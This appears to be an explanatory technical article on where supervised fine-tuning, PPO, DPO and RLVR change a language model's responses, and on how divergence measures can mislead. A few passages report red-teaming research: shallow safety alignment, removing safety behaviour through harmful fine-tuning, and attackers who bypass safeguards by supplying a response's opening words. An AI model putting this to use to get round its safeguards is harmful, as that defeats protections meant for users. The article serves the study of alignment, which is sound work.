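# Where fine-tuning and preference training change a language model's responses: the start, the stopping token, or tokens in between

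## Training methods, responses and the stopping token

Developers first train a large language model on a huge collection of documents to predict each next word or piece of a word. The result, called a *base model*, continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers the question and then stops.

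Studies of how fine-tuning and preference training change a language model's responses often examine three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model on its own responses, using scores from a second model called the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and needs no separate reward model.

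A response can run to thousands of words, and training need not change them all equally. The change could be mainly in the opening, in the decision to stop, or at scattered points in between. This matters because if an assistant's good behaviour depended on its first few words, anyone who could choose those words could bypass it.

### How a response begins and ends

Language models work in *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. The surrounding software draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, write the probability of a whole response as a product of these steps:

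$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before that position, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Two models that differ at a single early token can therefore produce entirely different texts, even if they would choose the same token at nearly every later position when given the same preceding tokens.

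Generation ends when the software draws a special stopping token, also called the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, or when the response reaches a length limit. The stopping token is part of the model's vocabulary, so it has a probability at every position. That probability is normally tiny in mid-sentence and larger once the answer looks complete.

An assistant also needs a chat template, which marks who wrote each part of the single string of tokens the model receives. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a template derived from OpenAI's ChatML format. Each message starts with an opening marker and a role name (system, user or assistant) and ends with a closing marker. These markers are the *template tokens*. The prompt ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the response starts right after. In this format the closing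 marker is also the stopping token, whereas the template of Tülu, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses an end-of-text token instead.

Lambert gives two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly continues with George W. Bush, then produces unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling act, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also starts with George W. Bush, but it finishes the sentence, adds another with the dates of his two terms, and stops. The first words are identical, and the visible differences are in what follows and when the text ends. This is a reason to consider the opening, the middle and the stop separately, though one example doesn't establish a pattern across models.

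### What supervised fine-tuning trains

SFT needs a dataset of prompts with good responses, written by people or, more often now, by other models. For one such example the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y$ is the example response and $|y|$ its length in tokens. As Lambert notes, this is the pretraining loss applied to different data, with the prompt masked out so that the model gets no training in predicting what users type. In conversations with several turns, some developers train on every assistant message and others only on the final one.

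Every token of the target response, including the stopping token at the end, contributes its own term to the training loss. These terms are weighted equally, but less probable tokens add more to the loss. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lambert's companion exercise fine-tunes a small base model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers that end with the stopping token.

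### What PPO trains

Preference training starts from a different kind of information. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. In the PPO route, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $R(x, y)$. The aim is then to find a model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

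The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses sampled from the model. The second penalizes the KL divergence between the model being trained and a frozen *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which training started. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

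Nothing in this formula mentions individual tokens, yet the model has to learn token by token. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, spell out the usual conversion. Each token gets a reward

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = |y| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each token receives its own KL penalty, and the last token also receives the score for the whole response. The last token is the stopping token if the model ended the response itself.

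That does not leave the earlier tokens without a signal. PPO credits each token with its *return* $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from that position onwards, and language-model training normally applies no discount for distance. The response score therefore counts in full in the return of the first token as well as the last. From this return PPO subtracts a forecast, $V(x, y_{<t})$, made by a further network called the value model, which estimates from the partial response how well things will turn out. The difference, $A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t})$, is the *advantage* (implementations usually compute a smoothed version of it). The quantity that PPO maximises is then

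$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context and a negative one makes it less likely. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the current model with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated this batch of responses. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is different from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. Clipping discourages large changes in a token's probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value Ivison and colleagues used, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability is more than 20 per cent higher than under the old model.

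Because the value model makes a new forecast at each position, the advantage can vary along the response. In an example from Lambert with invented numbers, the final reward is 0.73 and the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.73 over the response, so the advantage falls from 0.28 to zero. In a real run, the largest advantage in magnitude could just as well come late, for example on the token where a calculation goes wrong.

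Developers cap the length of sampled responses to save computing time, and a response that hits the cap has no stopping token. Reward models score these truncated responses unpredictably. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach the stopping token and penalising the rest, and Ivison and colleagues did this by giving truncated responses a large negative reward, such as −10. PPO with this penalty explicitly pushes the model to finish before the cap, regardless of what the human comparisons favoured.

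### What DPO trains

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and showed that the best possible model for any given reward function has a closed form. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, and the separate reward model drops out. What remains is a loss over preference pairs. It rests on one quantity, the log-ratio $s_\theta(y)$, which is positive when the model in training makes a response more probable than the reference model does and negative when it makes it less probable:

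$$s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a single pair the loss is then as follows, and training averages it over all the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one.

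The gradient shows where the signal goes. For a single pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, w \,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

with $w$ a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same $w$ multiplies every token in both responses, upwards in the preferred one and downwards in the rejected one. DPO has no value model to say that one token mattered more than another. The exception comes from the data: if two responses open with the same words, their terms for those words are identical and cancel, and the signal starts at the first token where they part.

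DPO also differs from PPO in that it trains on a fixed set of response pairs collected beforehand, rather than on responses sampled from the current model. Xu and colleagues constructed a small example of how this can shift probability to a response outside the training data. The reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has probability zero, however the model divides the remaining probability between the other two. A model that gives 0.1 to the first response and 0.9 to the third therefore fits the data perfectly, even though the third never appeared in a training pair. Real models are more constrained than this example, but it shows that knowing which tokens received a signal isn't enough to tell which tokens changed.

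### The order of training and the choice of comparison

OpenAI used the classic sequence for InstructGPT in 2022: SFT on a base model, then training a reward model from the SFT checkpoint, then PPO. DPO replaces the last two steps and also starts from the SFT model, which serves as its reference. Recent recipes are longer. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and a final reinforcement learning stage on roughly ten thousand prompts. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning, returned to SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then ran reinforcement learning again. Several 2026 models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, were made by training a group of specialist models and distilling them into one.

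The newer reinforcement learning stages often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, such as a grader for mathematics answers. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also drops PPO's value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage: the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

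Because training has so many stages, a description of what it changed must name the earlier model used for comparison. Ivison and colleagues report that the safety score of their base model, Llama 2, rose from 32.7 to 91.8 after SFT and 91.9 after DPO on their best preference dataset. The DPO model gained 59.2 points over the base model but only 0.1 over the SFT model, so practically all of the improvement came before DPO. Truthfulness rose substantially at both stages, from 32.7 for the base model to 56.6 after SFT and 69.3 after DPO.

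Changes in tokens, like changes in coarser benchmark scores, depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. Suppose SFT teaches a model to open with a direct answer, and DPO then changes only its choice of adjectives. At the first token, the final model differs greatly from the base model but not from the SFT model. Many downloadable "chat" or "instruct" models have been through several training stages, so comparing one with its base model measures their combined effect and cannot isolate the effect of SFT, PPO or DPO. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO and PPO models from the same SFT checkpoint on the same preference data. The PPO models scored 0.7 points higher on average and were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, but such scores do not show where in a response the changes occur.

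To find where a stage of training changed a model's responses, researchers have to feed the models from before and after that stage the same preceding text and compare their next-token distributions at each position (the per-token divergence). A large difference need not be an important one. Longer answers, a common result of preference training, might come from a lower stopping probability, or from one early token that opened a list and led the model to fill it. Researchers therefore need to find both the tokens at which the two models' choices differ and which of those differences produce the change in behaviour.

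## What it means for a change to be localised, and how to measure it

The claim that "fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens" can mean three things. It can mean that the tuned model's predictions differ most from the reference model's at those tokens, or that the training signal was strongest there. The strongest meaning is that changing only those tokens, and letting the reference model generate the rest, would reproduce the new behaviour.

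Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose training makes a model open with "Sure" instead of "Certainly" and changes nothing else. The original and trained models differ sharply at the first token, but swapping the two words would hardly change the rest of the answer. If the two responses in a DPO pair share their opening words, those words provide no training signal. The opening may still change, because training on later tokens updates parameters that the model also uses to generate the opening.

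### Comparing next-token distributions

When two models read the same preceding text, the usual measure of how far they disagree about the next token $v$ is the KL divergence at that position:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The per-token KL divergence is measured in *nats* when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If the text comes from the tuned model, the per-token divergences add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, which the PPO objective penalises. A graph of average divergence by position therefore shows roughly where in the response that total comes from.

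KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. If training moves nearly all the probability to a token that the reference model chose once in a thousand times, $D_t$ is about 6.9 nats. If training removes nearly all the probability from a token that the reference model chose a tenth of the time, $D_t$ is about 0.1 nats. The reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\text{ref}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$, is about 1.1 nats for the same removal if the tuned model still gives the token a one-in-a-million chance. Reporting only $\text{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{ref})$ will therefore understate the effect of training that works by suppressing tokens.

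The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the choice of order. It compares each model with the average of the two, $m$:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,m)$$

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. The measure can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, which limits how much any one position can add to an average. It also stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability. This happens under top-$p$ sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a proportion $p$ of the probability. The team mostly compared these shortened distributions, because they determine what a user would see, then repeated the comparison with estimates of the full ones.

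A simpler measure uses rank. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model write a response by always taking its most probable token, then looked up each token's rank in the base model's predictions. They called a position *unshifted* if the base model also ranked the token first, *marginal* if it ranked it second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked it lower. Rank is easy to interpret but coarse. A token that rises from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 can count as marginal if the base model gave most of the probability to one other token and ranked this one second. When a story needs a character's name and hundreds of names are about equally likely, a tiny change in probability can move a token down fifty places. Lin and colleagues also reported KL divergence and the base model's probability for each chosen token, which helps prevent misreadings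 based on rank alone.

### The token log-ratio and DPO's implicit reward

KL, JS and rank all leave out something that matters for preference training, namely whether training made the token actually in the text more or less likely. The token log-ratio supplies it:

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Summed over a response, the log-ratios give $s_\theta(y)$, the quantity in the DPO loss. A follow-up to the original DPO paper by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), *From r to Q*, worked out what the individual terms mean. For the model $\pi^*$ that best satisfies the objective of reward minus KL penalty,

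$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward attached to the token itself, and $V^*$ is the value of the text so far, which is the reward still to come, after subtracting the KL penalty, if the best model continued from there. The left side, often called the implicit token reward, is actually an advantage because it includes the change in value that the token causes.

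For example, suppose a response earns a reward of 0.7, all of it on the stopping token. The value is 0.2 before the first token, rises to 0.7 after it, and stays there until the response ends. The first token then has an implicit reward of 0 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, while the stopping token has an implicit reward of 0.7 + 0 − 0.7 = 0, even though it receives the entire reward. A large log-ratio shows where the outcome became more or less certain, which need not be where a human rater would say the response was good or bad.

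Rafailov and colleagues tested this reading on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management", and calculated the implicit reward of every token with the SFT model as reference. The rewards differed clearly at the altered tokens and were similar elsewhere in the two versions. The comparison with a reference model is essential because an absurd salary is improbable under both models, and the ratio removes the improbability they share. The researchers present the result as qualitative, and it rests on a handful of summaries they edited by hand. The equation holds exactly only for the optimal model, and how closely a trained model approaches that optimum depends on the preference data.

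The sign of an average log-ratio depends on which model produced the text. On text drawn from the tuned model, the expected log-ratio at a position equals $\text{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{ref})$, which is never negative. On text drawn from the reference model, it equals $-\text{KL}(\text{ref}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$, which is never positive. Rafailov and colleagues used this to explain why DPO training often makes even the preferred responses less probable. Developers commonly run SFT on the preferred responses first, so the reference model already produces text like them, and any movement away from that model lowers their average log-ratio. The average on preferred responses can therefore be negative even when DPO has learned the preference.

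Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models with DPO from an SFT version of Mistral 7B and averaged the log-ratio for each vocabulary token over a validation set. Most tokens became somewhat less probable, and a small share changed a great deal. That share grew as the researchers reduced $\beta$, the strength of the KL constraint. How concentrated a change looks therefore depends partly on $\beta$, and a result at $\beta = 0.1$ may not hold at 0.01.

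An average per vocabulary token also discards context, which can affect how much the models differ at a given word. The Qwen Pilot Team found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions of high divergence, even though the two models barely differed at the great majority of its occurrences.

### How a large change in stopping can look small

Suppose a base model opens with a direct answer 10 per cent of the time and with something else the other 90 per cent, and training reverses these proportions. Suppose also that, once the model has opened directly, the probability of its usual next token rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Finally, suppose that the probability of the stopping token falls from 0.02 to 0.01 at every position, while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Considering each change separately, and treating it as a choice between two options, gives these values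 in nats:

| Change | Base probability | Tuned probability | KL(tuned‖base) | JS | Log-ratio of the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct opening | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.37 | +2.20 |
| Next token after that opening | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.005 | +0.05 |
| Stopping token, at each position | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | −0.69 |

The change in stopping has by far the smallest divergence at any one position, but it doubles the average response from about 50 tokens to about 100, because the expected length is $1/p$ when the chance of stopping is a constant $p$. About 13 per cent of the base model's responses run past 100 tokens, compared with about 37 per cent of the tuned model's. A graph of KL by position would show a spike at the opening and then a line close to zero, so a reader might conclude that training had changed only how the model begins.

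Even summed over an average tuned response of 100 tokens, the changes in stopping come to only about 0.31 nats, less than a fifth of the divergence at the opening. A comparison of token ranks would not show the change, because the stopping token isn't the most probable token under either model at any position. The log-ratio shows it, at −0.69, but only where the stopping token was drawn, which is once per response. At each of the other positions, continuing adds about +0.01.

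In real models the stopping probability varies from place to place, but the problem remains. Suppose the model might stop only at the end of a paragraph, about once every 50 tokens, and training halves the probability of stopping there, from 0.6 to 0.3. The divergence at paragraph ends is then 0.18 nats, which is large enough to notice. But paragraphs end at different positions in different responses, so the average at any given position is again only about 0.004. Researchers who want to know whether training changed the decision to stop have to measure the stopping probability directly.

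### Locating the training signal

Comparing two finished models cannot establish which tokens most strongly affected the parameter updates during training. The direct measure is the size of each token's gradient, $\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\|$, averaged over training examples at each position. It shows how strongly a token would change the parameters if the training loss contained only that token.

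In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They measured the loss, the gradient size and the KL divergence from the original model at each token position, and all three were largest at the first few tokens. This is good evidence that the training signal and the change in the model can fall in the same place. However, this supervised fine-tuning removed safety behaviour, and the original training that instilled it may have distributed its signal differently.

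How much a group of tokens contributes to an update depends on the directions of their gradients as well as the sizes. Suppose an opening token has a gradient of size 2 and 100 later tokens each have one of size 0.1. If the later gradients all point the same way, they add up to size 10 and dominate the update. If their directions are unrelated, they add up to about 1, and if they oppose each other, they may cancel out. A graph of average gradient size by position would look the same in all three cases.

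The size of a token's gradient also has to be multiplied by the weight the training method gives that token. In PPO, for example, a token with a large gradient but an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

### Testing whether the tokens matter

Only an experiment that changes the text can show that particular tokens produce the behaviour. In a *token swap*, one model writes the response, a second model chooses the token at selected positions, and the first model continues from the resulting text. The Qwen Pilot Team call their version cross-sampling. At each step, they calculate the JS divergence between the next-token distributions of the base model and the RLVR model, and if it exceeds a threshold, they draw the next token from the second model.

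The swap can go in either direction. Putting the tuned model's choices into the base model's text tests whether those choices are sufficient for the improvement, and the reverse swap tests whether the improvement depends on them. In the team's mathematics experiments, a small share of tokens passed both tests. Many of the substitutes were plausible alternatives, so the swapped tokens may not look important to a reader.

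Prefilling is a simpler intervention that supplies a fixed opening and lets the model write the rest. Qi and colleagues found that giving base models the first words of a refusal was alone enough to remove most of the harmful answers. Prefilling tests only the effect of the opening, whereas a swap based on divergence can act anywhere in the response.

Results from both methods can be misread. The Qwen team also limited the number of swaps per response, after which the writing model finished the response alone. A limit of ten swaps always covers the *first* ten positions above the threshold, so a graph of accuracy against the number of swaps can't separate the effect of how many tokens changed from the effect of how early they came. Drawing the same number of positions at random from the whole response would separate the two. Swaps also miss any change that the measure used to select them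 misses. In the worked example, the change in stopping has a JS divergence of 0.0009 per position. With a threshold of 0.1, the procedure would never use the tuned model's prediction of whether to stop, so the base model's responses would stay the same length.

If swapping in a few tokens from the tuned model is enough to produce the tuned behaviour, the base model could already continue well from the resulting text. The tuned model may still differ at many other positions in ways that this test of behaviour doesn't detect.

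### Choices that alter the result

Researchers who apply the same measure to the same pair of models can still locate a change in different places if they set up the comparison differently.

The measured divergence depends heavily on which model wrote the text that both models read. In the earlier example, training raised the share of responses that open directly from 10 to 90 per cent. If training also changed the next token by 0.5 nats after a direct opening, but changed nothing after other openings, the average divergence at the second token would be 0.45 nats on text written by the tuned model. On text written by the base model it would be only 0.05 nats, because few of those responses open directly. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of responses.

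Lin and colleagues and the Qwen team scored the tuned model's own text, which shows what the base model would have to change to imitate the tuned model. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with base models on harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose safety training no longer held. Because a safety-trained model would hardly ever write such text unaided, the graph after the first few tokens is relevant to an attacker who can supply the opening, but it is a poor guide to how the two models differ in ordinary answers.

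The choice of reference model matters too, and the label "base" can mislead. In the Qwen team's main comparison, it means a model after pretraining. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model that had already been through post-training. Researchers also can't recover the effect of one stage by subtracting the divergences of others. If SFT raises the probability of an opening from 0.1 to 0.9 and DPO lowers it to 0.1 again, the final model gives that opening the same probability as the base model, even though both stages changed it substantially.

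The studies differ on most of these points at once, so their results aren't directly comparable:

| Study | Text that both models read | Models compared | Measure | Averaged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Tuned model's own responses | Tuned and base | KL, base rank, base probability | Absolute position |
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful answers by a third model | Safety-trained and base | KL | Absolute position |
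| Qwen Pilot Team | RLVR model's own responses | RLVR and base | JS | Normalised position |
| Liu and colleagues | Responses in a preference dataset | DPO and SFT | Log-ratio | Vocabulary token |
| Fu and colleagues | Responses by the model before safety training | Prompted and unprompted copies of one model | Symmetric KL | Absolute position and token |

Absolute position counts tokens from the start of the response. This aligns the openings of all responses but not their endings, because responses differ in length. Normalised position divides each token's index by the length of its response, which aligns the endings but blurs the openings. The first 1 per cent of a 100-token response is one token, but in a 4,000-token response it is 40, so a spike confined to the first three tokens would nearly disappear when averaged over those 40. On the normalised scale, the Qwen team saw a second, smaller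 rise in divergence towards the end, which absolute positions would have spread over a wide range.

Averaging by absolute position has another weakness, because only long responses have late positions. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models for safety and calculated the mean KL at position $k$ over all responses with at least $k$ tokens. On safety prompts, they found high divergence that persisted to late positions, and took it as evidence of deep alignment. They may be right, but the same pattern can appear because shorter responses drop out of the average. For example, if half the responses are 100 tokens long with a constant divergence of 0.05, and half are 500 tokens long with a constant divergence of 0.20, the average is 0.125 up to position 100 and 0.20 afterwards. The average rises although divergence is constant within every response, and it would fall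 if the short responses had the higher divergence. Using only responses of at least 500 tokens for the whole graph would remove this effect, but it would also exclude short answers, which in safety tests are often refusals.

Another confound especially affects the start of the response. A base model may rarely or never have seen the template tokens, and, as Lin and colleagues note, it may continue a bare question instead of answering it. A large divergence at the first token may therefore reflect uncertainty about whose turn it is more than a difference in how the models would answer. A few words later, the preceding text shows that an answer is under way, and the divergence falls whether or not training changed the answer's substance. Researchers can check for this by giving the base model some example exchanges or a plain-text layout familiar from pretraining, then measuring how much of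 the early peak remains.

The mean divergence at a position can be above zero even when nearly every response is unaffected there. If 95 responses out of 100 have zero divergence and five have 2 nats, the mean is 0.1 nats and the median is zero. If all 100 have 0.1 nats, the mean and median are both 0.1. The first pattern suggests rare, decisive changes, and the second suggests a slight change in every response. The Qwen Pilot Team therefore plotted the mean, the median and a band of percentiles together. The band was wide, and large divergences occurred sporadically throughout individual responses, so the smooth average curve did not represent any single response well.

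### Separating position from token

Some words tend to occur at particular positions. "Sure" mostly opens a response, so a high average divergence for "Sure" might be due to the word itself, or only to divergence being high for any word at the start. Fu and colleagues separated the effect of the word from the effect of its position while studying a safety-training method called on-policy self-distillation, or OPSA.

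OPSA uses two copies of the same model, a student and a frozen teacher. The teacher gets an extra instruction, which for harmful requests is to refuse. The student generates a response without that instruction, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two copies' next-token distributions at every position of the response.

The researchers took 500 responses that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful prompts before this training. At every position they calculated a symmetric divergence, the average of KL in the two directions, between the model with the refusal instruction and the model without it. Both copies read the same assistant text and share all their parameters, so unfamiliarity with the template cannot explain a difference between them.

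They then split the average divergence of each kind of token into two parts. Let $\mu(t)$ be the mean divergence at position $t$ over all the responses, whatever token occurs there. For a token $v$ that occurs $n_v$ times, at positions $t_1, \dots, t_{n_v}$ and with divergences $d_1, \dots, d_{n_v}$,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i} d_i}_{\text{average for the token}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i} \mu(t_i)}_{\text{position baseline}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i} \big(d_i - \mu(t_i)\big)}_{\text{token-specific remainder}}$$

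Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Sure" occurs 18 times at position 1, where the mean divergence is 1.2, and twice at position 50, where it is 0.1. Averaging these means over its 20 occurrences gives a position baseline of 1.09. If the average divergence of "Sure" itself is 3.0, the remainder is 1.91, so its position doesn't explain most of its divergence. If "The" occurs at the same positions with an average of 1.1, its remainder is only 0.01, so its average is high only because it usually comes early.

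In the real data, divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and had faded after about thirty. The ten tokens with the highest average divergence included the openers "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly" and markers of structured text such as "Title". For these tokens, the remainder was larger than the position baseline, so position alone does not explain their high averages.

Both models' distributions at a position depend only on the text before it, so the word "Sure" can't cause the divergence at its own position. A large remainder for "Sure" means that the refusal instruction makes an unusually big difference in contexts where the model went on to write "Sure". The remainders may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose the ten tokens for their high averages from those with at least 15 occurrences, and selecting the highest averages from small samples tends to inflate them. A remainder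 can also be too small, because a very common opener raises $\mu(1)$ itself. If every response began with "Sure", its remainder at position 1 would be zero, however large the divergence.

The same analysis also compared models after training. On the same 500 responses, the OPSA model was closer to the prompted teacher than a model trained by SFT on self-generated safe answers. This was expected because OPSA training minimises divergence from this teacher and SFT does not. Fu and colleagues used harmful prompts and attacks to test separately whether the OPSA model also behaves more safely.

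## Change at the start of the response

Tuned models usually differ from their base models most in the first few tokens of a response. Lin and colleagues showed this for ordinary answers in 2023, and Qi and colleagues for harmful requests in 2024. Both groups studied chat models of about seven billion parameters that are now several generations old. Later researchers have found the same pattern in newer chat models, but models trained to reason at length don't follow it.

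### Ordinary answers

Lin and colleagues found that 77.7 per cent of the tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 1,000 instructions were also the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2 per cent were in its top three. They call the remaining 8 per cent or so "shifted" tokens.

In one answer about a dog breed, the shifted tokens were mostly pleasantries and connecting words. The base model's first choice already matched the key word, "Chihuahua", and related details such as the breed's weight and length. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest of the answer fluently by itself.

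The base and tuned models differed most at the start of the response. The average KL divergence between them fell as the response continued, and the base model's probability for the chosen token rose to nearly 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chosen token's average rank in the base model's predictions was better than fifth.

These are rates, and a high early rate doesn't mean that most of the changes are early. If 7 per cent of the tokens in a 300-token answer are shifted, that is 21 tokens. Even if the first ten tokens were all shifted, the other 11 shifts would come later. Some of the shifted words can also come later in an answer. "Hello", "Thank" and "Great (question)" open answers, but "However" and "Instead" can introduce a caveat anywhere, "including" and "1" start lists, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", leads into a closing reminder.

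Llama-2-Chat went through SFT and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which includes methods such as PPO, so its figures can't be attributed to either stage alone. Lin and colleagues also compared two models that had only SFT, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with their base models. They found that 5 to 7 per cent of tokens shifted in all three pairs, slightly less than the Llama figures above imply, and that words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here" recurred among the shifted tokens. SFT alone can evidently shift about as many tokens as SFT followed by RLHF. This doesn't mean that RLHF adds nothing, because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which had been through preference training, so SFT may have copied a style that preference training first produced.

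*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same three categories to SFT and GRPO separately, on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. After SFT, 78.9 per cent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 per cent were shifted, which is close to Lin and colleagues' result despite the different tasks. GRPO changed far fewer tokens, with 95.1 per cent of positions unshifted and 0.2 per cent shifted. These percentages cover whole responses, so they don't show whether either method's changes came early, although the Qwen Pilot Team did find early divergence under RLVR.

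If base models can already write most of an assistant's answer, a suitable prompt might replace the training. Lin and colleagues tested this with their method, URIAL, which puts a system prompt and three example exchanges before the user's question. The example answers acknowledge the question, list points in detail and close with a summary and safety disclaimers. On the researchers' own benchmark, base models prompted this way matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat. This is good evidence that a prompted base model can produce much of the assistant style, but weaker evidence about the effect of openings alone, because the examples show complete answers, including how to end one.

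### An exception in reasoning models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, used a simpler measure, the share of positions at which two models' most probable tokens differ. This mismatch rate between an instruction-tuned model and a base model fell as the response went on and stayed low, as expected from Lin and colleagues' results.

The researchers then took text from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and scored it with two much smaller models, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version. The mismatch rate dropped steeply to about 0.2, then climbed to about 0.3 and stayed there. Much of the disagreement came at the start of individual sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several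 tokens. In the comparison of instruction-tuned and base models, mismatches were spread fairly evenly through each sentence.

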